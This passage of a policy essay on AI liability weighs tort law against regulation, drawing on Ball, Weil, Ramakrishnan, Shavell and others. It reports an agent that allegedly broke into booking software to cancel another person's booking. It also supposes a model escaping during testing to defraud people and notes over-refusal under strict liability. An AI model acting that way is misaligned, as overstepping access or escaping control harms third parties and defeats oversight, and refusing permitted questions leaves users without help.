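Bad rules also tend to last. Changing a regulation requires so many procedures that an agency may be unable or unwilling to do it, a problem Dickinson calls "ossification". He would instead rely on general law that predates these technologies, including tort, contract and criminal law. Judges apply this law to new facts one case at a time, so its principles can stay the same while the body of decisions grows.

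The history of panics is the weakest part of this argument. Comic books did not injure anyone physically, but elevators, another of his examples, can drop people down a shaft. People's fear of past technologies is weak evidence of whether a particular fear is justified now.

The argument from ignorance is stronger, but it applies to courts too. Most of the law Dickinson wants to keep is based on negligence, which requires courts to judge a developer's precautions. A court at least has a single accident to examine, while a regulator has to anticipate all the accidents that might happen. Courts are probably also harder to capture than an agency. Neither has a clear advantage in speed, because courts have to wait for a case that doesn't settle.

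### The same rules with or without AI

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025), Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects to liability rules written only for AI. He argues that a job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm, so he wants the law to focus on the harm and ignore the tool.

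Lyons directs much of his criticism at a Colorado law on the use of AI in "high risk" decisions such as hiring and lending. A company that takes all the steps the law requires gains only a presumption that it acted with reasonable care, which its opponent can rebut. He expects companies to avoid AI in these areas as a result, even where it would discriminate less than the people it replaced. He also expects big companies to cope much better than start-ups and nonprofits, which can't afford the same audits, lawyers and insurance.

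He prefers Utah's approach. Companies there must tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, and cannot use AI as a defence when they break consumer protection law. Under this approach, a company would face no extra liability for having used AI.

Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responds in The Regulatory Review to a Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when users break securities law with their tools, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. His article, *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, applies an economic test that assigns liability to the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Solowey argues that this is the user. A brokerage that uses a general-purpose model already has a compliance department, and even an individual investor can pay a lawyer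 to review one planned trade for less than it would cost to design a model that prevents every possible violation.

Solowey concedes that always blaming the provider would be simple and save legal costs. But plaintiffs and regulators would then go after the provider because it is famous and rich, and it would regularly pay for what its customers did. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that making AI providers fully liable for everything their systems produce "would probably bankrupt" them. Solowey also argues that the bill ignores limits in existing law. In most states, product liability covers injuries to people and property but not purely financial losses. Investors who bring private fraud suits usually have to show that the defendant intended to deceive.

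His argument is persuasive where a user broke the law and could easily have avoided doing so. It applies less well to accidents in which the user did nothing wrong.

Solowey's colleague Juan Londoño relies less on existing law. The Washington Post published his letter, *Who Should Be Held Liable When AI Causes Harm?*, on October 5, 2026. Four days later, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) wrote that a federal framework for AI could benefit consumers and the industry if it replaced differing state rules with a single national set. After the November elections, his *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argued for "light-touch" federal regulation.

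The common law may not provide one national rule, because most tort law is state law and the fifty states' courts can disagree about AI as easily as their legislatures can. A federal statute could remove those differences, but it might do so by blocking the lawsuits that Thierer and Dickinson want to rely on.

### Liability as a reason not to regulate

In September 2026 this argument became part of a public dispute with the leading AI companies. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of the most capable systems. David Sacks, by then chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied that they were free to slow down on their own. He told the companies to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability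 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Sacks also did not think the danger justified such a process. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of public fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

On September 16 Sacks shared an interview with Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, in which Lonsdale attacked regulation and said that AI companies should be liable for the damage they cause. Nine days later Lonsdale said that some leading AI companies' warnings about existential risk were a dangerous attempt to shape policy. He is an investor in Anthropic, one of the companies he was criticising. *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026) reports his concern that stronger regulation could let a few big companies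 shape the rules for everyone, which is Dickinson's point about capture.

Other conservative writers took up the idea the same month. Bolt (2026), in *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like*, presented existing tort law as the way to hold AI companies accountable. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, argued that liability is much better than regulation at making companies act safely. BMW and Mercedes had permission in Germany to sell cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but in 2026 both paused and went back to systems drivers must supervise. The companies blamed costs. Kessler thinks the real reason was that a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash in an eyes-off car, but the driver for a crash in a supervised one.

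That is a reasonable guess about motives. If it is right, liability stopped a product that regulators had approved, which also shows that liability can be stricter than regulation.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, agreed with Lonsdale about liability but argued that regulation is also needed. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he points out that aviation has both, and says that commercial flight would not be safe without the regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that the rules for cars, drugs and financial services also combine government standards, compliance checks, incident reporting and liability. The investor Mark Cuban asked who would write new liability laws for AI, or work out how to apply existing ones.

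Marcus had already faced this argument at a Senate hearing in May 2023, when Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said that companies usually capture the agencies that regulate them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus replied that lawsuits would be too slow, since they can take a decade or more, and that existing law had gaps. For example, nobody knew whether Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, also protected AI companies. Hawley, however, proposed a new federal right to sue over harm from AI rather than relying on existing law, and by 2026, according to Marcus, he supported both liability and regulation.

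Marcus is right that a country can have both tort liability and regulation. The European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026, and it also has the AI Act, whose detailed rules Lyons criticises. Sacks reasonably worries about an approval process that replaces product liability, but Congress could require approval and still let victims sue. The aviation example doesn't settle whether Congress should require approval. Dickinson could accept that liability and regulation are compatible and still object that an AI regulator would be ignorant and easily captured.

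*AI companies must be held liable* (2026), the Daily Press's reprint of a New York Times editorial, calls liability "an incomplete answer" but a powerful one that is already available. It urges people to start suing so that judges have real cases to work on. The editorial is more moderate than Marcus, who goes too far when he writes that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation.

### An accident with nobody provably at fault

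The hardest cases for existing law are those in which an AI system hurts a stranger and nobody can show that a person was careless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an incident in Australia that is close to such a case. A man left it to his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone else's booking.

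Suppose the same thing happens at an American clinic. The agent cancels another patient's appointment to make room for its user, and the delay in treatment leaves that patient with $50,000 in extra medical bills. The user made an ordinary request. The developer tested the agent as thoroughly as its competitors test theirs, and the patient can't identify anything else the developer should have done.

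A negligence claim fails if the victim can't prove that the user or the developer was careless. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, expects that victims of AI will often struggle to prove this. They know far less about the system than its developer does, and it may be impossible to tell whether the harm came from poor work or from the normal imperfections of a good system.

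Product liability is strict for manufacturing flaws, like the kettle's cracked handle, but Herbosch explains that most AI errors come from training, which courts usually treat as design. The plaintiff would then have to show that the developer could reasonably have made the agent safer, which is nearly what she failed to prove before. The developer must also warn users about the agent's limits, but that does little to help a stranger.

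If a human assistant had cancelled the appointment while on the job, the employer might have had to pay even if it had hired and supervised the assistant carefully. A court could extend that rule to AI agents. Solowey doubts that this would be simple, because even if the AI provider counted as the employer, the court would have to decide whether the agent was acting within the scope of its "employment".

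In the original fitness-class version, the victim's loss is purely financial, so product liability would usually not cover it. She might get her money back from the gym under her contract, but then the gym would bear a loss it may have done nothing to cause.

At the clinic, the patient or her health insurer would most likely pay the $50,000. Herbosch thinks outcomes like this are bad for victims and weaken the incentive to prevent harm, but he still favours adjusting existing law over replacing it. For example, courts could treat bad training data like a manufacturing flaw, which would make the developer strictly liable for it. They could also borrow the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice. If a developer was careless, and there was a 30% chance that its carelessness caused the harm, the patient would collect 30% of her loss, or $15,000. This rule would not help the patient at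 the clinic, because she can't prove carelessness.

California made a smaller change with a 2025 law that, according to the law firm Jones Walker, limits the defences open to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI. Limiting defences doesn't solve the patient's problem, which is a lack of evidence.

Some supporters of existing law could accept this result. Dickinson's approach would leave the patient's problem to the courts, which might extend the employment rule to AI agents in some later case. The first victims would bear their own losses in the meantime. The result under Solowey's principles is less certain. He thinks liability makes sense when a company could have foreseen a harm and prevented it, and the developer may not have foreseen this one. But no user broke the law here, and Herbosch argues that the developer is generally the party best placed to make an AI agent safer. The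 patient could therefore win under the least-cost-avoider test.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, the policy writer Dean Ball asks what should happen if an attacker misleads an AI system in a way its user could not have foreseen, and a third party loses money. He doubts that individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should carry all of these risks, and concedes that people who want more liability for AI "have a point".

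Lyons's argument seems to require a change in the law. He says that the same harm deserves the same treatment whether a person or a machine caused it, but the patient might have collected damages if a human assistant had cancelled her appointment. He writes that if AI reveals a gap in legal protection, "the fault is with the law", so he could support a new rule to help her, as long as it applied to both people and machines.

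Lonsdale's position is the most favorable to the patient. If companies must pay for the damage they cause, the developer owes her $50,000. But that is strict liability, which existing law would probably not apply here. A Rhode Island bill comes closer than existing law to what he described. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, it would make developers pay for injuries to people who were not using the system, if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent or intentional. The patient would have a good claim under that bill, because a person who hacked into a clinic's computer to cancel her appointment would have acted intentionally.

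## The view that the tort system itself endangers innovation

Lonsdale's rule would bring many more AI disputes to American courts, and some free-market writers think those courts threaten a new industry at least as much as a regulator would. These writers take much of their history from Peter Huber and George Priest, who argued that judges had greatly expanded liability since the 1960s and left the country worse off.

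Huber called the enlarged system a "litigation tax", meaning that businesses raise their prices to cover the lawsuits they expect, so every customer pays. In his book *Liability*, he compared the system to a casino, where most injured people get nothing and a few win a fortune. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, cites the book in a discussion of AI and defamation.

The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* repeats the judgement of Priest, a legal scholar at Yale, that the civil courts are more powerful than any regulatory agency. Priest thought the main effect of the change was to redistribute wealth, not to create it. If he is right about the courts' power, a country that chooses lawsuits over regulation will still have its industries regulated, but by judges and juries who consider one accident at a time.

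### How strict liability displaced contract

Dean Ball, who was uneasy about leaving every AI loss with the user, tells this history at length in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2025). For most of American history, he writes, buyers and sellers agreed by contract who would pay if something went wrong, and tort law filled the gaps. This worked less well once people were buying cars, drugs and electrical appliances from large corporations on take-it-or-leave-it terms. An injured buyer could sue for negligence, but often lost if he had contributed to the accident at all.

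In the mid-20th century a group of judges and scholars, including Roger Traynor, William Prosser and Guido Calabresi, set out to make manufacturers pay for injuries so they would compete on safety. Traynor's court, the California Supreme Court, ruled in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964) that a seller was strictly liable in tort even if its contract with the buyer limited its liability. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "restatements" of the law judges often follow, endorsed strict product liability the same year. Most states recognised it within a few years, as Ball recounts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

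Ball objects partly because no legislature or electorate voted for these changes. He also thinks they took away a choice. Suppose a manufacturer could sell a ladder for $100 and accept liability for accidents, or for $80 to a buyer who accepts the risk. Under the old law, the buyer could choose. Once courts ignore contracts that shift the risk to the buyer, the manufacturer has to charge everyone $100.

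Ball's main example is the weedkiller Roundup. In 2014 a burst hose soaked Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper, in it, and a few months later doctors diagnosed him with lymphoma. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, which appeals reduced to $21 million, and the thousands of suits that followed have cost the manufacturer more than $10 billion. Ball finds it absurd that a jury can overrule the Environmental Protection Agency, which considers the chemical unlikely to cause cancer. He says the World Health Organization agrees with the agency, but the WHO's cancer research arm classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015, so the jury was choosing between experts who disagreed.

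Ball also blames the new rules for the insurance crisis of the 1980s, when towns, day-care centres and vaccine makers struggled to buy cover, and cites a 1987 article by Priest on the subject.

He first wrote that manufacturers were strictly liable for bad designs as well as for mistakes in assembly. He corrected this in a note dated February 25, 2025, explaining that it had been true for several decades, but that the American Law Institute's third restatement in 1998 moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test, which is more like negligence. Under this test, the court weighs the danger of the design against what a safer one would have cost.

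The correction matters more for AI than for most products. Courts usually treat training as design, as Herbosch explained, so the strict rule Ball fears would not cover most AI errors unless judges changed the law again. Ball's summary also overstates how harsh the old rule was. Even at its strictest, the rule required a plaintiff to show that the product was defective, not only that it had caused the injury.

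### Why software escaped and AI may not

Software companies mostly avoided this revolution. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball explains that tort law deals mainly with physical harm, which is hard to trace to an intangible product. Negligence is also hard to prove because lawyers have struggled to say what a reasonably careful programmer does. And users accept long licences that disclaim all liability for the developer, though courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical goods. Ball thinks software's freedom from lawsuits is one reason it has driven so much of American growth over the past two decades.

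No statute created this protection, so judges can take it away. Ball thought they had started to. Apple paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over its iPhone battery software, and Snap faced a lawsuit over a "speed filter" that showed users how fast they were moving and led to terrible car crashes. (Ball writes that Snap was found liable, but the appeals court only let the case go ahead.)

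Ball expects AI to put much more pressure on the courts. He predicts that as AI systems take over office work, firms will let them make larger decisions with less supervision, and that some of those decisions will hurt people outside the firm. He doubts that judges will tell all these people that nobody is to blame, and quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella: "No society is going to allow for some human to say, 'AI did that.'" Since judges built strict product liability without waiting for legislators, Ball thinks that they could extend it to AI in the same way and that only a statute could stop them.

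His forecast seems accurate so far, at least for software in general. A California jury held Meta and YouTube liable in 2026 for designing platforms that addicted a user, according to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) also mentions a major verdict in New Mexico. These cases concerned social media, but a plaintiff suing over the design of a chatbot can now cite them.

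### Delay, shared blame and small companies

Kevin Frazier, whose support for a federal moratorium Weil had criticised, co-wrote the R Street essay on America's "litigation addiction". The University of Texas School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media* lists it as an R Street article of November 13, 2025. The essay accepts some liability, for instance when a defective system causes a tangible injury, and would keep general consumer, contract and property law, much as R Street's Thierer would. It objects to making lawsuits the main way of governing AI and opposes new liability statutes such as the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would hold developers to what the essay considers vague standards.

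One of their complaints is that courts are slow. An AI case can involve years of argument over access to a company's internal records, then more years of expert disputes and appeals. By the time it produces a precedent, the technology has changed. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, imagines a juror who has to decide whether a company chose reasonable safety tests ten years earlier. Ball adds that nearly all tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so very few set precedent. Slow and scarce precedent is a serious problem for Thierer and Dickinson, who rely on judges to adapt the law case by case, but it is less of a problem for deterrence. If a company expects to still be in business in eight years, the prospect of paying $10 million then gives it a reason to be careful today.

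The R Street paper also argues that it will be hard to work out who caused an injury when several companies have built, adapted and deployed the same system. A company can't price its legal risk if it doesn't know how a court will divide the blame. Some states add to this uncertainty by letting a victim collect the full award from any one of the defendants held liable.

Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent from the Chinese start-up Monica that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone in America, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the accident. If a court in a state with joint and several liability held both Monica and Anthropic liable and Monica never paid, Anthropic could owe all the damages.

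The authors expect small companies to suffer most, because only the largest can afford the lawyers and settlements. Hersch and Viscusi's *Tort Liability Litigation Costs for Commercial Claims* reports that between 1988 and 2004, insurers in Texas spent an average of $35,000 (in 2004 dollars) defending each commercial claim that led to a lawsuit. Most start-ups could survive a bill like that, but a dispute about how a model learned to do something harmful would probably cost far more. But plaintiffs prefer to sue rich companies, as the Manus example shows, which gives small ones some protection. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

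The essay is also a little inconsistent about how many lawsuits to expect. It warns of an "avalanche of litigation", but says that arbitration clauses, limits on class actions and strict rules about who may sue will keep many injured people out of court. Both could happen if companies pay to settle weak claims while people with good ones give up, but the essay offers no figures on AI cases to show that this is likely.

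Their warning against holding machines to a higher standard than people is better founded. They write that self-driving cars are already about ten times safer than human drivers, and that demanding perfection from them would lead to more deaths. How much this matters depends on how much safer the machines are. Suppose an ordinary car causes $1,000 of harm a year, and its driver is at fault for half of it and so pays $500. A self-driving car that is ten times safer causes $100 of harm. Even if strict liability made its maker pay for all of that, the maker would owe less than the driver. But a self-driving car that caused $600 of harm would also be safer than the ordinary car, and its maker would owe more than the driver.

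This is an argument against strict liability in particular. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence suits AI better than the alternatives, partly because a court applying negligence can give weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders.

Some people outside the free-market camp also worry about lawsuits. Goldberg and Hansen (2025), in *New PPI Report Warns*, urge states not to let people sue over AI without proof of harm. They wrote it for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank with ties to the Democratic Party.

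### How much of the money reaches victims

The R Street paper states that "seventy to eighty cents of every dollar" in tort costs pays for lawyers and administration, which would leave victims with 20 to 30 cents. The available studies put victims' share at about half.

The essay's figure for the growth of tort costs, seven percent a year from 2016 to 2022, closely matches one from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform. The Chamber is a business group with no interest in making the courts look efficient, but an earlier edition of its study, *Tort Costs in America* (McKnight and Hinton, 2022), found that 53% of tort costs reached claimants in 2020. RAND's *Costs and Compensation Paid in Tort Litigation* (1986) put the share at roughly half in 1985, and Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* puts it at 46%. Ball also uses about 50%.

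The mistake may come from misreading a ratio. Hersch and Viscusi found that legal and other costs in Texas came to 75 cents for each dollar that claimants received, or 83 cents when the claimant hired a lawyer and sued. But 75 cents in costs for each dollar received is 43% of the $1.75 total.

Another possible source is the consultancy Tillinghast's estimate, reported in Insurance Journal (2003), that only 22 cents of each dollar compensates victims for economic losses. But the other 78 cents include money victims receive for pain and suffering.

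The error makes the system look much worse than it is. On McKnight and Hinton's figures, getting $20,000 to the quarry's neighbours costs about $37,600. If lawyers and administration took 70 to 80 cents of each dollar, it would cost between $67,000 and $100,000.

Losing half is still a poor result for a system meant to compensate people. Justia gives overheads of 20% for state workers' compensation programmes and 15% for the federal programme that pays people injured by vaccines. But only part of the lost half goes to lawyers. The Economic Policy Institute points out that Tillinghast's totals included insurers' administrative costs, and that legal fees on both sides came to less than a third of the total. McKnight and Hinton count insurers' gross profits too. Car accidents make up $196.5 billion of their $443 billion total, so the average may be a poor guide to lawsuits against AI companies.

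High overheads weaken compensation more than deterrence. A company that has to spend $188 for every $100 its victims receive has, if anything, more reason to prevent accidents.

### Contracts that AI systems negotiate

The R Street paper proposes replacing lawsuits with disclosure rules that get stricter as the risk grows, supervised trials of new products, standards written by industry and cheap ways to settle ordinary disputes. Courts would enforce the standards instead of creating them. The paper presents this as an alternative to heavy-handed regulation, but a duty to test and document a risky system before release is still a light form of ex ante regulation.

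Ball concludes that simply defending the status quo is the riskiest choice. The industry would have to defeat liability bills in fifty states and Congress, year after year, and one adverse court decision could undo that work.

His most original proposal is to return to contracts, with AI systems negotiating them. A business that wanted to use an AI agent would have its own AI system negotiate with the developer's. AI "actuaries" would estimate the risk of that particular use, and the terms would depend on their estimate. The developer might promise to cover millions of dollars of losses for a florist automating its orders, but would offer a hospital much less generous terms. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies, and developers would have to publish basic facts about their models' training, security and test results. Participating AI companies would receive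 protection from tort claims.

The scheme partly answers the old complaint that ordinary buyers can't negotiate with a large corporation, because a small shop could have a tireless negotiator that understands every clause. But negotiators still need leverage, and if only three or four companies sell the best models, a customer may have to accept their terms.

### People who signed nothing

Readers of the second essay soon asked about bystanders. In the comments on Hyperdimensional, one reader, whom another calls Cullen, argued that Ball had missed the central question of what happens when a careless developer injures someone with whom it has no contract. Someone has to bear that loss, and leaving it with the victim is as much a policy choice as moving it to the developer. Cullen thought the developer should pay because it is more to blame and could have prevented the harm far more easily.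 Another commenter pointed out that the developer and the victim have no "privity", or direct contractual relationship, so a contract can't settle what one owes the other.

Ball's essay suggests that the AI systems could estimate the chance of harm to third parties and write compensation for them into the contract. In the comments, he added that contracts have long dealt with some harms of this kind, and that he suspected injuries to truly uninvolved bystanders were relatively rare. He allowed that some form of tort liability might have to remain for those injuries.

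The parties seem to have little reason to volunteer to protect strangers. Take the patient who lost $50,000 because someone else's AI agent cancelled her appointment. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 1,000, a promise to compensate her adds $50 to the expected cost of the deal. Once shielded from her tort claim, the developer and its customer can save that $50 by not making the promise. A legislature could require the promise, but one that covered accidents that were nobody's fault would amount to strict liability, which Ball was trying to avoid.

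Ball concedes that the contract scheme would probably not cover catastrophic harm on its own. His example is a drug company that accidentally starts a pandemic while doing research with an AI scientist. He doubts that ordinary liability does much to prevent such disasters either. He suggests collective insurance, like the federally supported scheme for nuclear power, or technical standards aimed only at catastrophic risks.

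### Safe harbours and private regulators

Ball would encourage companies to follow standards with a safe harbour, which protects those that comply from liability. His essay describes two versions. In one, a central regulator, perhaps resembling the Food and Drug Administration, could set rules for AI developers and limit their liability in exchange. In the other, the industry or a standards body could publish best practices, which companies may ignore if they give up the protection.

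Cullen objected that the second version is less of a compromise than it sounds. Companies can already cite industry standards as evidence that they took reasonable care, but a jury is free to disagree. Under Ball's plan the jury would lose that freedom, and the companies themselves might write the standards.

Ball's paper on private governance partly meets this objection by putting licensed, independent bodies in charge of the standards. The plan has seven parts:

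1. A legislature sets up a government commission, which licenses private regulators that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. AI developers can choose to join one of these regulators, which certifies that they meet its safety and security standards and audits them once a year.
3. A certified developer is safe from all tort liability for harm that results when other people misuse its models.
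4. The commission periodically audits each private regulator and decides whether to renew its licence.
5. A developer that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent gets no protection.
6. A private regulator can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its rules.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a private regulator that does its job negligently.

Ball wants several private regulators to compete, which should keep costs down and encourage new methods of oversight. The danger is that developers will all choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, his proposal removes protection from every developer a private regulator certified if that regulator loses its licence. If one company's model causes a major harm and its lax regulator loses its licence, a careful company with the same regulator also becomes open to lawsuits, so both have a reason to choose a stricter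 one. The threat is weaker if most of the leading developers share one regulator, because the commission might hesitate to expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

Companies would remain liable for their own conduct. If an OpenAI model escaped during testing and began defrauding people online, Ball thinks OpenAI could and should face tort liability. He wants to exclude liability for misuse by others because he sees AI as a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and nobody can sue the phone company because a swindler used its lines. He argues that because intelligence plays a part in everything people do, a court could call almost any misuse of it foreseeable. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and asks whether whoever sells the water should be liable forever for everything anyone does with that intelligence.

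The comparison with the phone company is imperfect. Ball himself says that only the developer can take primary responsibility for certain tasks, including monitoring for illicit requests and resisting attempts to get around safeguards. A phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to write the fraudster's script. Ball also notes that many of the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, whereas his plan would be voluntary for developers.

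Under the safe harbour, victims of misuse would bear losses that a careless developer might otherwise have to pay for. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to steal $2,000 from each of 10,000 people, and the developer was careless in a way that its regulator's standards didn't cover. Ordinary carelessness doesn't remove the protection, so the victims can sue only the criminal, who may be impossible to find or may have spent the money. Ball says legislators could end or weaken the protection for incidents above a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage, but this theft comes to only $20 million. He also says they could replace the safe harbour with a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care. The victims could then try to prove otherwise in court, though Ball expects some developers would decline to join on those terms.

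## The view that regulation should come first and tort law fill gaps

Ball would let developers choose whether to accept oversight, and would protect those that accept it from some lawsuits. Other writers would make oversight compulsory and keep the lawsuits. Much of their reasoning goes back to the economist Steven Shavell. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) set out four tests for deciding which dangers to leave to the courts and which to control in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and how much each system costs to run.

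### Shavell's tests applied to AI

Companies usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, which favours leaving the matter to the courts. In the earlier example, a quarry near some houses should spend $60,000 on mats because they prevent $80,000 of expected damage. For a second quarry, miles from anyone, the same mats might prevent only $4,000. A regulator who can't tell the two apart has to order mats for both or for neither, and is wrong about one of them either way. Under strict liability, each company pays for the damage it causes, so it can compare the cost of the mats with the damage they would prevent at its own site. AI developers likewise know far more about their systems than officials do. Their advantage is smaller than the quarry's, though, because they don't fully understand the systems either, and a company can't respond to a risk it hasn't noticed.

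Companies' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation when the possible harm is very large. A company worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $5 billion one. A regulator can require precautions against the larger disaster beforehand. Any large developer could pay for everyday AI accidents, so inability to pay is not a reason to regulate those.

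Regulation also has an advantage over tort law for some harms because the victims are unlikely to sue. If a chatbot error costs each of ten million people $3, the total is $30 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the victims may live in many jurisdictions, and that courts can't easily compensate some harms, such as interference in an election. By contrast, someone hit by a self-driving car probably knows whom to sue.

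Courts cost less to run than regulation because they act only after someone is hurt, while officials have to check whether companies are obeying a rule even in years without an accident. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, builds on this difference. If there are 1,000 quarries and an inspection costs $5,000, inspecting each once a year costs $5 million. If three have accidents that lead to lawsuits, at $200,000 in legal costs each, the courts cost $600,000. The saving matters less for frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a handful of companies to inspect.

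Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents, and that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) found that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. AI can cause ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong refund policy, and create serious hazards, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Weil believes that most of the expected harm lies in disasters nobody could pay for. On these tests, that is a reason to regulate, unless his punitive damages can solve the problem of payment.

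### Tort law as a supplement

Van der Merwe and colleagues call tort law's role in governing frontier AI "important, albeit subsidiary". If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation over tort law. They would use tort law to fill the gap until Congress acts, and keep it afterwards because regulators can fall behind the technology or be influenced by the companies they supervise. They think an industry would find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency. They are wary of safe harbours like Ball's because a company that is protected from lawsuits once it meets a standard has little reason to do better, and understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage.

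They agree with the R Street paper that courts develop the law too slowly for a technology that changes this fast, although they allow that the prospect of a long lawsuit can itself make a company careful. Weil's answer is the statute he already wants, since companies would respond to what they expect to pay without waiting for a verdict. This is a good answer to the complaint about speed, but it gives up the advantage that tort law already exists, because Weil's plan, like a licensing law, would have to get through a legislature.

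Van der Merwe and colleagues also doubt that tort law can deal with a catastrophe that kills thousands of people. The company may not have enough money to pay the damages, and judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because making a defendant pay so much seems unfair. Weil accepts that existing law falls short here, but would collect the money earlier, through punitive damages for near misses. That helps with a company's limited assets, but judges could find a punitive award of 200 times the actual loss just as unfair.

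Their less familiar objection is that companies may misjudge risk. Tort law works through each company's estimate of what it will have to pay, so the companies most eager to release a system will tend to be those that underestimate the danger. Suppose five developers could each release a similar system, earn $80 million and cause an expected $100 million of harm. They estimate the harm at $50 million, $90 million, $100 million, $110 million and $150 million. The average estimate is correct and four developers hold back, but the one that expects only $50 million of harm goes ahead. Economists call the same effect in auctions the "winner's curse", because the highest bidder is often the one who overvalued the prize.

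Van der Merwe and colleagues would make every developer of a sufficiently powerful system take certain precautions, regardless of how risky the developer thinks the system is. Weil would require insurance, so the developer would also have to persuade an insurer to cover the risk. Insurers would catch many of developers' mistakes, but a developer can shop around, and the insurer with the lowest premium may also have underestimated the risk.

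Weil also replies, more broadly, that regulators don't know what to require. He contrasts AI with nuclear power, where a regulator can order precautions that engineers know will make a plant safe. For very capable AI, he thinks no set of rules would ensure safety short of a worldwide ban on systems above some level of capability. But a rule can be worth having without ensuring safety. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release could prevent some disasters even if nobody knows how to prevent them all. Weil expects companies that face liability to adopt such clearly worthwhile precautions anyway. That is probably true of developers that take the risk seriously, but less true of the developer that expected only $50 million of harm.

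### Negligence or strict liability

Van der Merwe and colleagues left open how strict the tort part of the mix should be. One of them, Ramakrishnan, has since argued for negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Ramakrishnan says that most scholars who write about AI liability have dismissed negligence too quickly.

An important part of his case is that AI greatly benefits people who pay the developer nothing. Suppose a model is very good at finding security flaws in software, and the developer earns $1 million a year from this feature. Programmers use it to repair software that everyone relies on, which saves other people $20 million, while criminals use it to do $5 million of damage. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the damage and receives nothing for the wider benefits. The developer therefore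 removes the feature, which saves it $4 million but costs everyone else the $20 million benefit. A court applying negligence can consider the $20 million when deciding whether offering the feature was reasonable. If it was, the developer owes nothing and keeps the feature.

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for general-purpose models because they have so many uses. A developer facing strict liability might keep offering its model but train it to refuse far too many questions, such as those about the safe dose of a common medicine.

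Weil again answers that the government should subsidise the benefits, which he considers more precise because it can direct the money to the kinds of AI development that produce them. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2018 article in which Shavell also calls strict liability combined with subsidies the right response in principle.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change decisions about particular features. If the government gave the developer $20 million for research, the developer would still remove the security feature, because keeping it would lose $4 million a year. To change that decision, the government would have to pay more than $4 million a year for that feature specifically, and officials would need to set a similar payment for every useful but risky thing a model can do. That takes a lot of expertise, and Weil's case against regulation is that officials don't have it.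 Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger here, although his own rule requires a jury to weigh the same benefits after an accident.

Weil's other answer concerns the decision to build or release a system at all. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that a negligence court considers only which further precautions the developer should have taken. If a model does something dangerous that current science can't predict or prevent, the court can't name a missing precaution, so the developer isn't liable.

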